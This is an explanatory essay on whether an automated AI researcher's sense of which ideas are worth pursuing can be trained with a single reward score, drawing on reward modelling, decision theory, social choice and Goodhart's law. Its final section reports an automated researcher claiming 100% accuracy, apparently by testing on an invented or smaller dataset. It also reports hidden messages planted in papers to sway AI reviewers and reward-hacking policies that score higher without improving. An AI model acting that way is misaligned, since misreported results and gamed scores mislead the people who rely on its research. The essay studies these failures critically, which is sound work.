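# Learning scientific taste: how an automated researcher could judge what is worth discovering without a single reward score

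## What is scientific taste, and what is a scalar reward?

Scientific taste, or research taste, is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out, and which results matter. Scientists have long used the word about each other, but taste has become a technical matter because AI systems built on large language models can now carry out several steps of research by themselves, from idea to experiment to conclusion. Such an automated researcher produces ideas much faster than anyone can pay to test them, so it needs a way to rank them. The usual way to train a machine to rank things is to reduce the value of each to a single number.

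Something close to this happened in 2025 with Robin, a FutureHouse system that looks for new uses of existing drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The system went through 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model then compared the ten write-ups two at a time, and the system ranked them from these verdicts. Every later experiment concerned the top entry, which was getting cells behind the retina to engulf more waste. The choice worked out reasonably well, since it led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that nobody had proposed for this disease and that increased this engulfing in cell cultures. But the other nine mechanisms went untested, so nobody knows whether the ranking put the best one first.

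*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits taste into three abilities: choosing a problem, designing the experiments, and interpreting the results. Robin's run involved all three. Picking the mechanism was a choice of problem, and deciding which of thirty candidate drugs to try, and on what cells, was experimental design. Interpretation mattered too, because the system's own analysis found a 7.5-fold increase with ripasudil while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase, and the larger effect would make a stronger case for the next step.

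A researcher can have one of these abilities without the others, and a lab can run careful experiments on a question that nobody needs answered. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, argues that an AI agent spends its budget badly if it proposes experiments with predictable outcomes or is confidently wrong about what they will show, even if it runs every experiment correctly. Kanke also cites a 2026 risk assessment in which the evaluator METR examined agents inside four leading AI companies and found no sign that any company was leaving its research agenda or budget to them. Agents write much of the code at such companies, but people still seem to choose what to work on.

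### Three working definitions

To train or test taste, researchers have to replace it with something they can measure, and they have picked quite different things.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations. They define the impact of a paper p as the number of citations it can expect over its whole future:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂(p) is the number in the second, and E is the expected value. By this definition, a model has good judgement if it can usually pick the paper with the higher I from two in the same field and period. It is good at having ideas if the ideas it proposes have a high I on average. Since nobody can observe an endless sum, the team uses a finite number of years. They justify using citations partly through David Hume's idea that a standard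 of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as such a verdict.

Other benchmarks also use the later literature. *TastyBench* used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper picks up citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a model write proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then scores how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026.

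*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tests whether a model agrees with people who know the field. The model compares pairs of proposals for AI safety research (the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems), and the right answer is the proposal an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with those answers an estimated 77% of the time, so the answers are somewhat unreliable.

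Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by speed. The model under test gets a fixed problem with a numerical score, proposes experiments and interprets the results. The same separate coding agent does the programming for every participant, so a model gets no credit for writing good code. If the best human expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and the model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. Both times are for experiments run one after another, so a factor of two means the model needs half the time on the same hardware, not that it could manage with half the hardware.

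By the citation measure, the best of the ten ideas is the one whose paper other researchers would build on most, or at least mention most. By the measure of agreement with experts, it is the proposal that reads best to experienced people, whether or not it would have worked. The compute measure cannot be used to choose among the ten if they are ten different problems, because it applies only after someone has picked a problem and attached a score to it. However, it is the only one of the three that compares judgement with experimental results. A claim that an AI system has or lacks taste therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

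### How a reward trains a policy

Whichever definition one prefers, the standard way to train a model towards it is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that reads the temperature and turns a heater on or off to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each temperature. The policy starts out random, so the temperature swings wildly. Training repeatedly shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The reward is called "scalar" because it is a single number.

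When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the answer usually gets one number as its reward. For an automated researcher, the prompt might be a recent paper and the answer a proposed follow-up study. Training makes the kinds of proposal that scored well more probable, and the score is the only feedback the policy receives. If a reader has two pages of comments on why an idea is fascinating but will probably fail, they have to be reduced to a single number, such as 0.4.

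In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model as it was before this training. D measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets how much the drift costs. Developers add the penalty because a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law), and a policy that drifts far enough can raise its reward without getting any better.

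The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer. No instrument measures the quality of research ideas, so developers build a substitute called a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how good people would find an output. It usually learns from pairwise preferences, which are judgements that one of two items is better, with no score for either. Tong and colleagues give the common reason for this, which is that there is no objective, universal scale for scoring a single idea, and comparing two ideas is easier and more reliable.

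The Bradley–Terry model is the formula that turns such judgements into scores. It assumes that each item i has a hidden score rᵢ, and that the chance of a judge preferring i to j depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ))

If idea A has a score of 2 and idea B a score of 1, A wins with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A gap of two points would make it 88%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Robin used a version of this model to rank disease mechanisms.

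Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from human choices. Developers take a language model and add a small component that outputs one number for each text. The model scores both texts in every pair in the data, and the formula converts the scores into a probability of the human's choice. Training adjusts the model to raise that probability by lowering its negative logarithm, called the loss. If the human preferred A, the scores above give a loss of 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the human's choice would have a probability of only 27%, and the loss would be 1.31. After training on enough pairs, the model can score ideas that nobody has compared, and those scores become the reward.

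The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same predictions as scores of 102 and 101, and the scores have no zero point. A reward model built this way can estimate which of the ten ideas would win a comparison, but not whether all ten are a waste of the budget.

### What can be checked and what cannot

Software can score some tasks without a panel of judges. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code can compare the answer with 77 and return 1 or 0. Code that a model writes can be scored with unit tests, which run it on known inputs and check the outputs. Training on such signals, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, drove much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be scored this way because there is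 no definitive answer to compare it with, so someone has to weigh its clarity, accuracy and completeness.

In research mathematics, it is now easier to check whether a result is correct than whether it matters. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 42% of them came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A certificate guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem, which nobody had done four days after the release, but that question has a definite answer. The evidence that the results matter is much weaker. Leech and colleagues report that they cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems chose the problems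 on that list, and their ranking is an opinion that a proof checker cannot confirm.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems, proofs and refutations the countable part of mathematics, a residue of the work, and says that its product is human understanding. Even if one doesn't go that far, rewarding correctness alone is a problem for training. A reward of 1 for every correct theorem is the same for a trivial theorem as for a deep one, and trivial ones are easier to find. John von Neumann had a similar worry about human mathematicians. In a passage reproduced in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, he warned that a field following the line of least resistance could become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". A reward for correctness would not prevent this, since every one of those details could be correct.

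Significance is hard to check because it depends on what other researchers go on to do with a result, which can take years to become clear. In some fields, no outcome will be available in the near term. Baig and colleagues point out that research on AI safety often involves forecasting risks from future systems, so they use human judgement as their ground truth. Under each of the three definitions of taste, the model learns from a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for significance: a citation count, a recorded preference or a benchmark score.

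### What one number loses

Suppose the proxy is good, and two of the ten ideas receive accurate scores out of ten for novelty, soundness (how likely the method is to work) and importance.

| | Novelty | Soundness | Importance | Total | Total with novelty doubled | Total with soundness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 9 | 2 | 7 | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| Idea B | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 21 | 27 |

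Idea A is a long shot that nobody has tried, and idea B is a safe extension of known work. With equal weights, both total 18. If these totals serve as scores, the Bradley–Terry model gives each idea a 50% chance of winning, as it would for two copies of the same idea. A researcher would run a small pilot study for A to see whether the method can work at all, but for B would question whether the answer is worth having. The total doesn't show this difference, so a policy that receives only the total can't tell which weakness to fix.

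The last two columns show a harder problem, because the order changes with the weights and experienced researchers do not share a set of weights. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers discussing proposals they had scored differently. They attributed 21% of the disagreements to differences in how people valued importance, tractability and novelty, or in how they combined them into an overall preference. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn some blend of these weights, possibly one that none of the researchers holds. Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

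An evaluation can also keep several scores separate instead of combining them into one. *BioDisco* (2025), a system of cooperating AI agents that generates hypotheses, is evaluated with a separate Bradley–Terry model for each of novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability, so each hypothesis has four scores. The best argument for a single score is that someone with the budget for only one experiment must eventually rank the hypotheses. It is still an open question whether that ranking has to be fixed in advance and built into training, or can wait until someone knows the budget, the state of the field and the competing ideas.

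Reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, but people's preferences drift, as Lambert also notes. Giving an automated researcher taste therefore raises three questions. Can a model learn scientific value from human evidence such as citations and stated preferences? If so, must the model receive that value as a single number? And can the standard change after training, when a discovery changes what is worth looking for?

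## Can the value of a discovery be put in one number?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a single number, covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If he is right, this includes the goals of science. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

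*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) suggests that everything we call intelligence serves the single goal of maximizing reward. On this view, an agent develops perception or knowledge because it would earn less reward without them. Scientific taste would presumably arise the same way, since an agent that kept choosing hopeless experiments would make few discoveries and earn little reward.

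Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar reward can handle goals with several parts, because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) dispute this in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. One difficulty is that someone must first pick the weights, and in the earlier table the weights decided whether the long shot or the safe extension ranked higher.

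### The axioms behind the number

The best argument for one number is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between options that may involve chance, such as a project with a 40% probability of success. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", and pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, which means indifference.
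- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p at which pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function u gives every option a number such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

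The numbers come from the preferences. Suppose the best result a lab can hope for is a new treatment, with a utility of 1, and the worst is learning nothing, with a utility of 0. If the head of the lab is indifferent between a modest result for certain and a 30% chance of the treatment with a 70% chance of nothing, the modest result has a utility of 0.3. A project with a 40% chance of the treatment and a 60% chance of nothing has a utility of 0.4, so she should prefer it to the modest result. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

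This argument assumes only that someone compares whole options consistently, so novelty and importance can be different kinds of thing. The axioms do exclude some goals that people hold. For example, a biologist who wouldn't accept any chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen, whatever the scientific gain, violates continuity because she has no break-even probability.

### From a utility to a reward

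A utility for a whole course of research is not yet a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

With this definition the four axioms are enough, but computing the reward may require a complete memory of everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for "first t, then A". For every step t there must be a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, these two gambles are equally good:

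1/(γ(t) + 1) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) · B

1/(γ(t) + 1) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) · A

In terms of utilities, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)). A step can shrink the difference in utility between two possible futures but can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent them. The result also depends on assumptions about what the hypothesis means, chiefly that a goal is a set of preferences over histories and that one policy is better than another if the histories it produces are eventually always preferable.

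Preferences between discoveries easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a lab would rather discover X than Y, but once it has discovered X, it would rather discover Y than X a second time. The order has reversed, so no Markov reward that depends only on "the agent found X" can express the preference. Treating "X, for the first time" and "X, again" as different events fixes this, because they can then have different rewards. But the value of a finding then also depends on what has already been found, so a reward model that scores a write-up without knowing the literature will get such cases wrong.

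In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind of specification, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example has two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states.

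A lab has a similar goal if it wants to test a hypothesis in two experiments with different methods, P and Q, in either order. Suppose the reward for each experiment depends only on that experiment and its method. The totals for "P then Q" and "Q then P" then add up to the same sum as the totals for "P then P" and "Q then Q", because both sums contain the same four rewards. So the two mixed plans can't both score higher than the two plans that repeat a method. The remedy is again to let the reward depend on what was done earlier, in this case on which method was used first.

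Memory does not help with every goal. Suppose a lab wants the most important results it can get, provided that its work is reliable enough on average. Each project has an importance and a margin by which its reliability exceeds the lab's minimum. Project A has an importance of 3 and a margin of 0, B has 5 and −1, and C has 0 and 1. The lab prefers A to B because B falls short of the minimum. But if the lab flips a coin between A and C, the average importance is 1.5 and the average margin is 0.5, while a flip between B and C gives 2.5 and 0. Both flips meet the minimum, so the lab now prefers the one with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and another that violates continuity.

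They also cite a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more goals than scalar ones, and reply that the extra goals violate at least one axiom. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the same question for goals that have several objectives or are sensitive to risk. The dispute is therefore mostly about what to do when a sensible-looking goal conflicts with an axiom, which the theorem can't settle because it only states what follows from the axioms. Someone who thinks the axioms define rationality will tell the lab to replace its minimum with a penalty for unreliability, while someone who thinks the minimum is reasonable will give up the independence axiom.

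### Shared criteria, different weights

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, doubted that scientists could agree on one ordering even in principle. His 1970s essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five criteria for a good theory. It should be accurate, so that its consequences agree with experiment and observation. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the observations that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated. And it should be fruitful, disclosing new phenomena or new relationships among known ones. Kuhn was writing about the choice between existing theories, whereas taste has to work before the results are known. Fruitfulness is the criterion closest to taste, because it concerns what a theory will lead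 to.

The criteria are imprecise and they conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which used a stationary central earth to explain how stones fall. Copernicus's system was simpler if one counted the circles needed for the broad features of planetary motion, one per planet against Ptolemy's two, but calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system. Kuhn adds that the gains in accuracy would never have come if nobody had found other reasons to prefer the Copernican system. A reward for accuracy alone would have given astronomers no reason to work on Copernicus's system.

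Even when two theories are compared only on accuracy, each can be more accurate about different things. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the measured weights of substances before and after burning, which supporters of the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn thinks they could differ on this without breaking any rule of science.

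Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the imprecision is also a problem of weights. If "simple" can mean "uses few circles" or "is quick to compute", one can split it into two precise criteria, but must then decide how much each counts. Kuhn concluded that many ways of combining the criteria are equally rational and that nothing singles one out. The safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues recorded were in much the same position when they agreed about a proposal's qualities but ranked it differently.

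### Three criteria that run in a circle

One might hope to avoid weights by simply counting criteria. Suppose a panel ranks three new ideas on each of three criteria.

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on novelty and importance, B beats C on novelty and feasibility, and C beats A on feasibility and importance. Each idea loses to another by two criteria to one, so there is no best idea. The majority preference is not transitive, even though each criterion's ranking is. A knockout contest would still produce a winner, but it would be whichever idea sat out the first round. If A and B meet first, for example, A wins and then loses to C.

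We can fit a Bradley–Terry model by treating each criterion as a judge who compares every pair once. Each idea then wins three of its six comparisons. The best-fitting scores make each idea's expected number of wins match its actual number, and equal scores do this exactly. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although one idea in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that could give each pair its own probability would get 0.64. Forcing an order by giving A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the loss to 0.92, mainly because the model then assigns a high probability to A beating C.

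More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A thousand judges who split in these proportions would produce the same equal scores as a thousand who tossed coins, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a panel has firm, conflicting views or no views at all. Real panels will rarely divide so evenly, and if some majorities were larger than others, the fitted scores would differ. But whenever the majorities form a circle, no set of scores can reproduce them all. Some training methods work with such preferences directly, without assigning each idea a score.

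Awarding points for each rank doesn't break the tie either. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, every idea totals six. A wins if novelty counts double, B wins if feasibility does, and C wins if importance does. The result depends entirely on the weights, which is the problem counting criteria was meant to avoid.

### Arrow's theorem and the replies

Okasha shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He applies a 1951 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining the rankings of a society's members into one, treating criteria as voters and theories as candidates. Arrow asked for a rule that meets four conditions. The rule must produce an overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are (unrestricted domain). If every criterion ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking must too (weak Pareto). The overall order of two theories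 must depend only on how the criteria rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is distinct from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence). Finally, no single criterion may always prevail (non-dictatorship).

With three or more theories, no rule meets all four of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting meets the last three but produces no ranking when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable rules for choosing theories, but if Arrow's conditions apply, there are none. Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two options, but an automated researcher seldom has so few. Robin, for example, had ten mechanisms to rank.

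Okasha favours a solution from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, which don't show whether A is slightly or vastly more novel than B, or how a gain in novelty compares with a loss of feasibility. Acceptable rules exist if they can also use magnitudes, but only if those magnitudes are in some way comparable across criteria. This works, for example, when every criterion has a true zero and no negative values, because one can then compare percentage changes, such as a 10% loss of feasibility and a 15% gain in importance.

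Okasha's example of a rule that works is Bayesian. It ranks theories by their prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. A funder who multiplies an idea's chance of success by its importance if it succeeds does something similar. The chance of success is a probability, so halving it has a clear meaning, but it is less clear what it means for one discovery to be twice as important as another. Okasha doubts that even differences in fruitfulness, the criterion that matters most here, are meaningful. Where Sen's solution works, many rules still meet the conditions, so the weights are again a matter of choice.

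Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, answers two critics. Jacob Stegenga objected that criteria are rarely comparable enough for Sen's solution, and Okasha largely agrees that it works only in some cases. Michael Morreau objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply at all, because some criteria are rigid. If one theory has fewer free parameters than another, it could not have had more, so a rule needn't handle rankings in which it has more. Okasha accepts that some criteria are rigid but replies that an impossibility result can still hold when fewer rankings are possible. For two criteria, one rigid and one not, he reports a partial result by John Weymark. If neither criterion allows ties, an acceptable rule exists, but among any three theories, one criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

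Morreau's objection is weaker for research ideas than for finished theories. An idea's novelty depends on what others have published, and its feasibility depends on the available instruments, so neither ranking is rigid. Someone designing a reward in advance has to allow for changes in these rankings.

Other replies change the rule's inputs or what we expect from the rule. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes verdicts that mean the same thing on every criterion. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, replaces rankings with grades and combines them by Majority Judgment, which uses the median grade. In the example above, A might be "excellent" on novelty and "fair" on feasibility while B is "good" on both, which gives the panel more information than the rankings did. The panel must still agree that "good" novelty is worth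 as much as "good" feasibility. Marcoci and Nguyen, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, argue that the threat disappears once we take seriously the subjective elements in Kuhn's account. Bradley similarly defends a more nuanced view of what scientific rationality requires. These replies may well succeed in defending the rationality of scientists, but they are less helpful to a developer who wants one score to represent them all.

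### Ideas that are neither better, worse nor equal

Each criterion so far ranks every pair of ideas, but the philosopher Ruth Chang questions whether things can always be ranked by overall value. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Most people would hesitate to pick one or to call them exactly equal. Chang proposes that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal, being "on a par".

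Chang's *Hard Choices* argues that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better, and the argument also applies to research ideas. Suppose a researcher judges that a risky new idea, A, is neither better nor worse than a safe extension, B. A slightly better instrument then makes possible an improved version, A+, which is clearly better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B. But the researcher may still judge that A+ is not better than B, and in that case A and B were not equally good.

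A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this. If A and B have equal scores and the instrument adds half a point, the model predicts that A+ will beat B 62% of the time. Suppose instead that people who see no winner choose at random, so that A and A+ each beat B half the time, while A+ nearly always beats A. To fit these choices, A and A+ would both need the same score as B but very different scores from each other.

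Chang distinguishes parity from incommensurability and incomparability. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, but people can often rank such things anyway. For example, a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a good life than a slice of apple pie, although no unit measures both. Options are incomparable if no relation of overall value holds between them. The distinction between incomparability and parity matters little for a utility function, because completeness fails in both cases. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can therefore encode only goals that rule out incomparability and incommensurability.

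Some philosophers think that parity is an illusion, and that one option is better or the two are equal but people just don't know which. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them, and still find neither better. That reply is less convincing for research, where the researcher doesn't know how either experiment will turn out. But two people could know exactly what a deep theorem and a modest treatment led to and still find neither more valuable. Other philosophers suspect that words like "better" are merely vague. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that a central argument of Chang's for parity relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Parity is therefore a contested explanation, but the pattern of judgements it is meant to explain is a problem for a single score on any account that accepts those judgements.

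The usual way of collecting preferences hides cases where neither option seems better to the person choosing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that data for aligning AI systems generally come from people who must name a winner and may not answer that two options are incomparable. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang similarly complains that current AI systems do not recognise hard choices and simply force a solution. Allowing a "neither" answer would be an easy improvement, but it would not by itself show whether the person found the ideas equal, on a par or too uncertain to call.

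### The researcher still has to choose

In practice, a lab with money for only one experiment has to choose one, so somebody ranks the ideas whether or not they are comparable in theory. That person also has a good reason to be consistent. A lab that switched projects whenever two out of three criteria favoured the change would leave B for A, A for C and C for B, starting again each time.

A number can also describe any choice once someone has made it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to write a reward for any fixed policy that picks one action in each state. The reward is +1 when the agent takes that action and −1 when it does anything else. This reproduces good and bad policies equally well, because the reward is built from the policy's choices. Whoever writes it must already know what to do in every state, so a lab can't use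 it to decide which experiment to run next.

Describing each choice with a number is therefore much easier than learning one fixed number in advance and optimising it safely. If a panel picks A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday, each day's winner can be scored 1 and its loser 0. But no fixed scores reproduce all three choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The head of the lab can break the cycle by choosing weights for this year's budget, and drop them next year if a new instrument makes A feasible. A reward learned in advance has to account for such changes before they happen. It could take the state of the field as an input and still return one number, but then someone must supply examples of how value changes with the field, including for discoveries that nobody has made.

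The size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can construct a reward from preferences that satisfy their axioms, but those preferences include break-even points between gambles. Developers usually have only a record of which of two items people preferred. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that record bases the gap between two ideas on how often judges agree, not on how much better one idea is. If 98% of judges prefer a tidy experiment to a slightly less tidy one, the gap is 3.9 points. If 60% prefer a possible breakthrough to a routine study, the gap is 0.4. A policy that maximises the average score would value the first improvement almost ten times as much as the second, even if every judge in the majority would give up the tidy experiment for a small chance of the breakthrough. Training makes such errors more harmful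 because it favours whatever the score overrates.

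## What goes wrong when a stand-in for scientific value is optimised?

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", an observation now known as Goodhart's law. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same can happen to a score for research ideas. The score may rank ideas fairly well while nobody acts on it, but become unreliable once an automated researcher generates thousands of ideas and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

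Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: choosing by a proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. A panel that funds the highest-scored proposals will tend to fund ones it overrated.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave an automated researcher a classification task and secretly flipped 20% of the labels, so no honest method could expect much more than 80% accuracy. Below that ceiling, higher accuracy meant a better method. Two runs reported 100%, apparently because the system had tested its method on a smaller or invented dataset.
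- Causal: the proxy predicts value, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the value. Suppose careful labs do sound work and also share their code, so that shared code predicts sound results. A careless lab that starts sharing code to improve its score doesn't make its results any sounder.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. Luo and colleagues mention a report that some researchers hid messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers. Software can do something similar, as when a rule in Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s, gained credit by claiming other rules' discoveries.

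*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that regressional errors don't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection has some merit, because a noisy score is just as noisy before anyone optimises it. But regressional errors are the easiest to calculate, and they show how much value can be lost by optimising a proxy even when its link to that value doesn't break down.

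### The best of 1,000 ideas

Suppose each idea has a true value V, and a reader's score U adds an independent error X:

U = V + X

Let V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 draws is about 3.24 on average, so someone who could see the true values would get an idea worth about 3.24. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 proxy scores is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 on average.

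To find out what the winner is really worth, we can use an identity that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to reward models:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Both variances are 1, so the expected value is half the score, or 2.29. The other half is luck.

| Number of ideas | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if it had been visible |
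|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The overestimate grows with the number of ideas, but so does the true value of the winner. With errors like these, searching through more ideas always helps, though by less than the increase in scores.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional errors are the easiest kind to correct, since Bayesian statistics can account for them. Here the correction is to halve every score, which makes the forecasts accurate on average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the lab still picks the same idea. The ranking changes only if some scores are noisier than others. An idea with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1, while an idea with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5. To prefer the second idea, the lab has to know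 how reliable each score is, which it can't learn from the score alone.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are hardly ever huge. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, half of them lie between −1 and 1, but a few run into the hundreds. The winner of 1,000 ideas then typically has a score of several hundred, nearly all of it error. True values rarely exceed 3, so they have almost no influence on which idea wins. The winner's expected true value is less than 0.01, compared with 2.29 under normal errors, so the lab would do about as well by picking at random.

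The difference lies in how a very high score comes about. With normal errors, the likeliest way is for the value and the error both to be fairly high. With heavy-tailed errors, it is a single enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general for independent values and errors. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then as the threshold t rises,

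E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

so the ideas above a very high threshold are worth no more than the average idea. If the error's tail is light enough and there is no upper limit on value, the same expectation grows without bound.

A few papers receive far more citations than most, and they can distort a journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a year. The impact factor of *Acta Crystallographica Section A* jumped from about 2 to about 50 in 2009 because researchers cited one article, on a widely used computer program, thousands of times. Anyone who chose the journal for its impact factor that year relied on an average that described hardly any of its papers.

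Heavy tails also weaken the penalty that developers use to keep a policy close to the original model. Suppose that, with probability c/t, a policy produces an output with reward t, and otherwise behaves as the original model does. Its average reward rises by about c, however rare the output is. Kwa and colleagues show that if the rewards are heavy-tailed, the penalty for this change approaches zero as t grows. The policy can therefore have a very high average reward and a tiny penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

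Kwa and colleagues then found that the rewards from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for inputs with unusually high rewards found some, but the original model was so unlikely to produce them that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 units of divergence for less than 0.03 of extra reward. These results are reassuring about those two models but are weaker evidence about a score based on citations or future discoveries. The guarantees for light tails also assume that errors are independent of value, which they think is false in practice.

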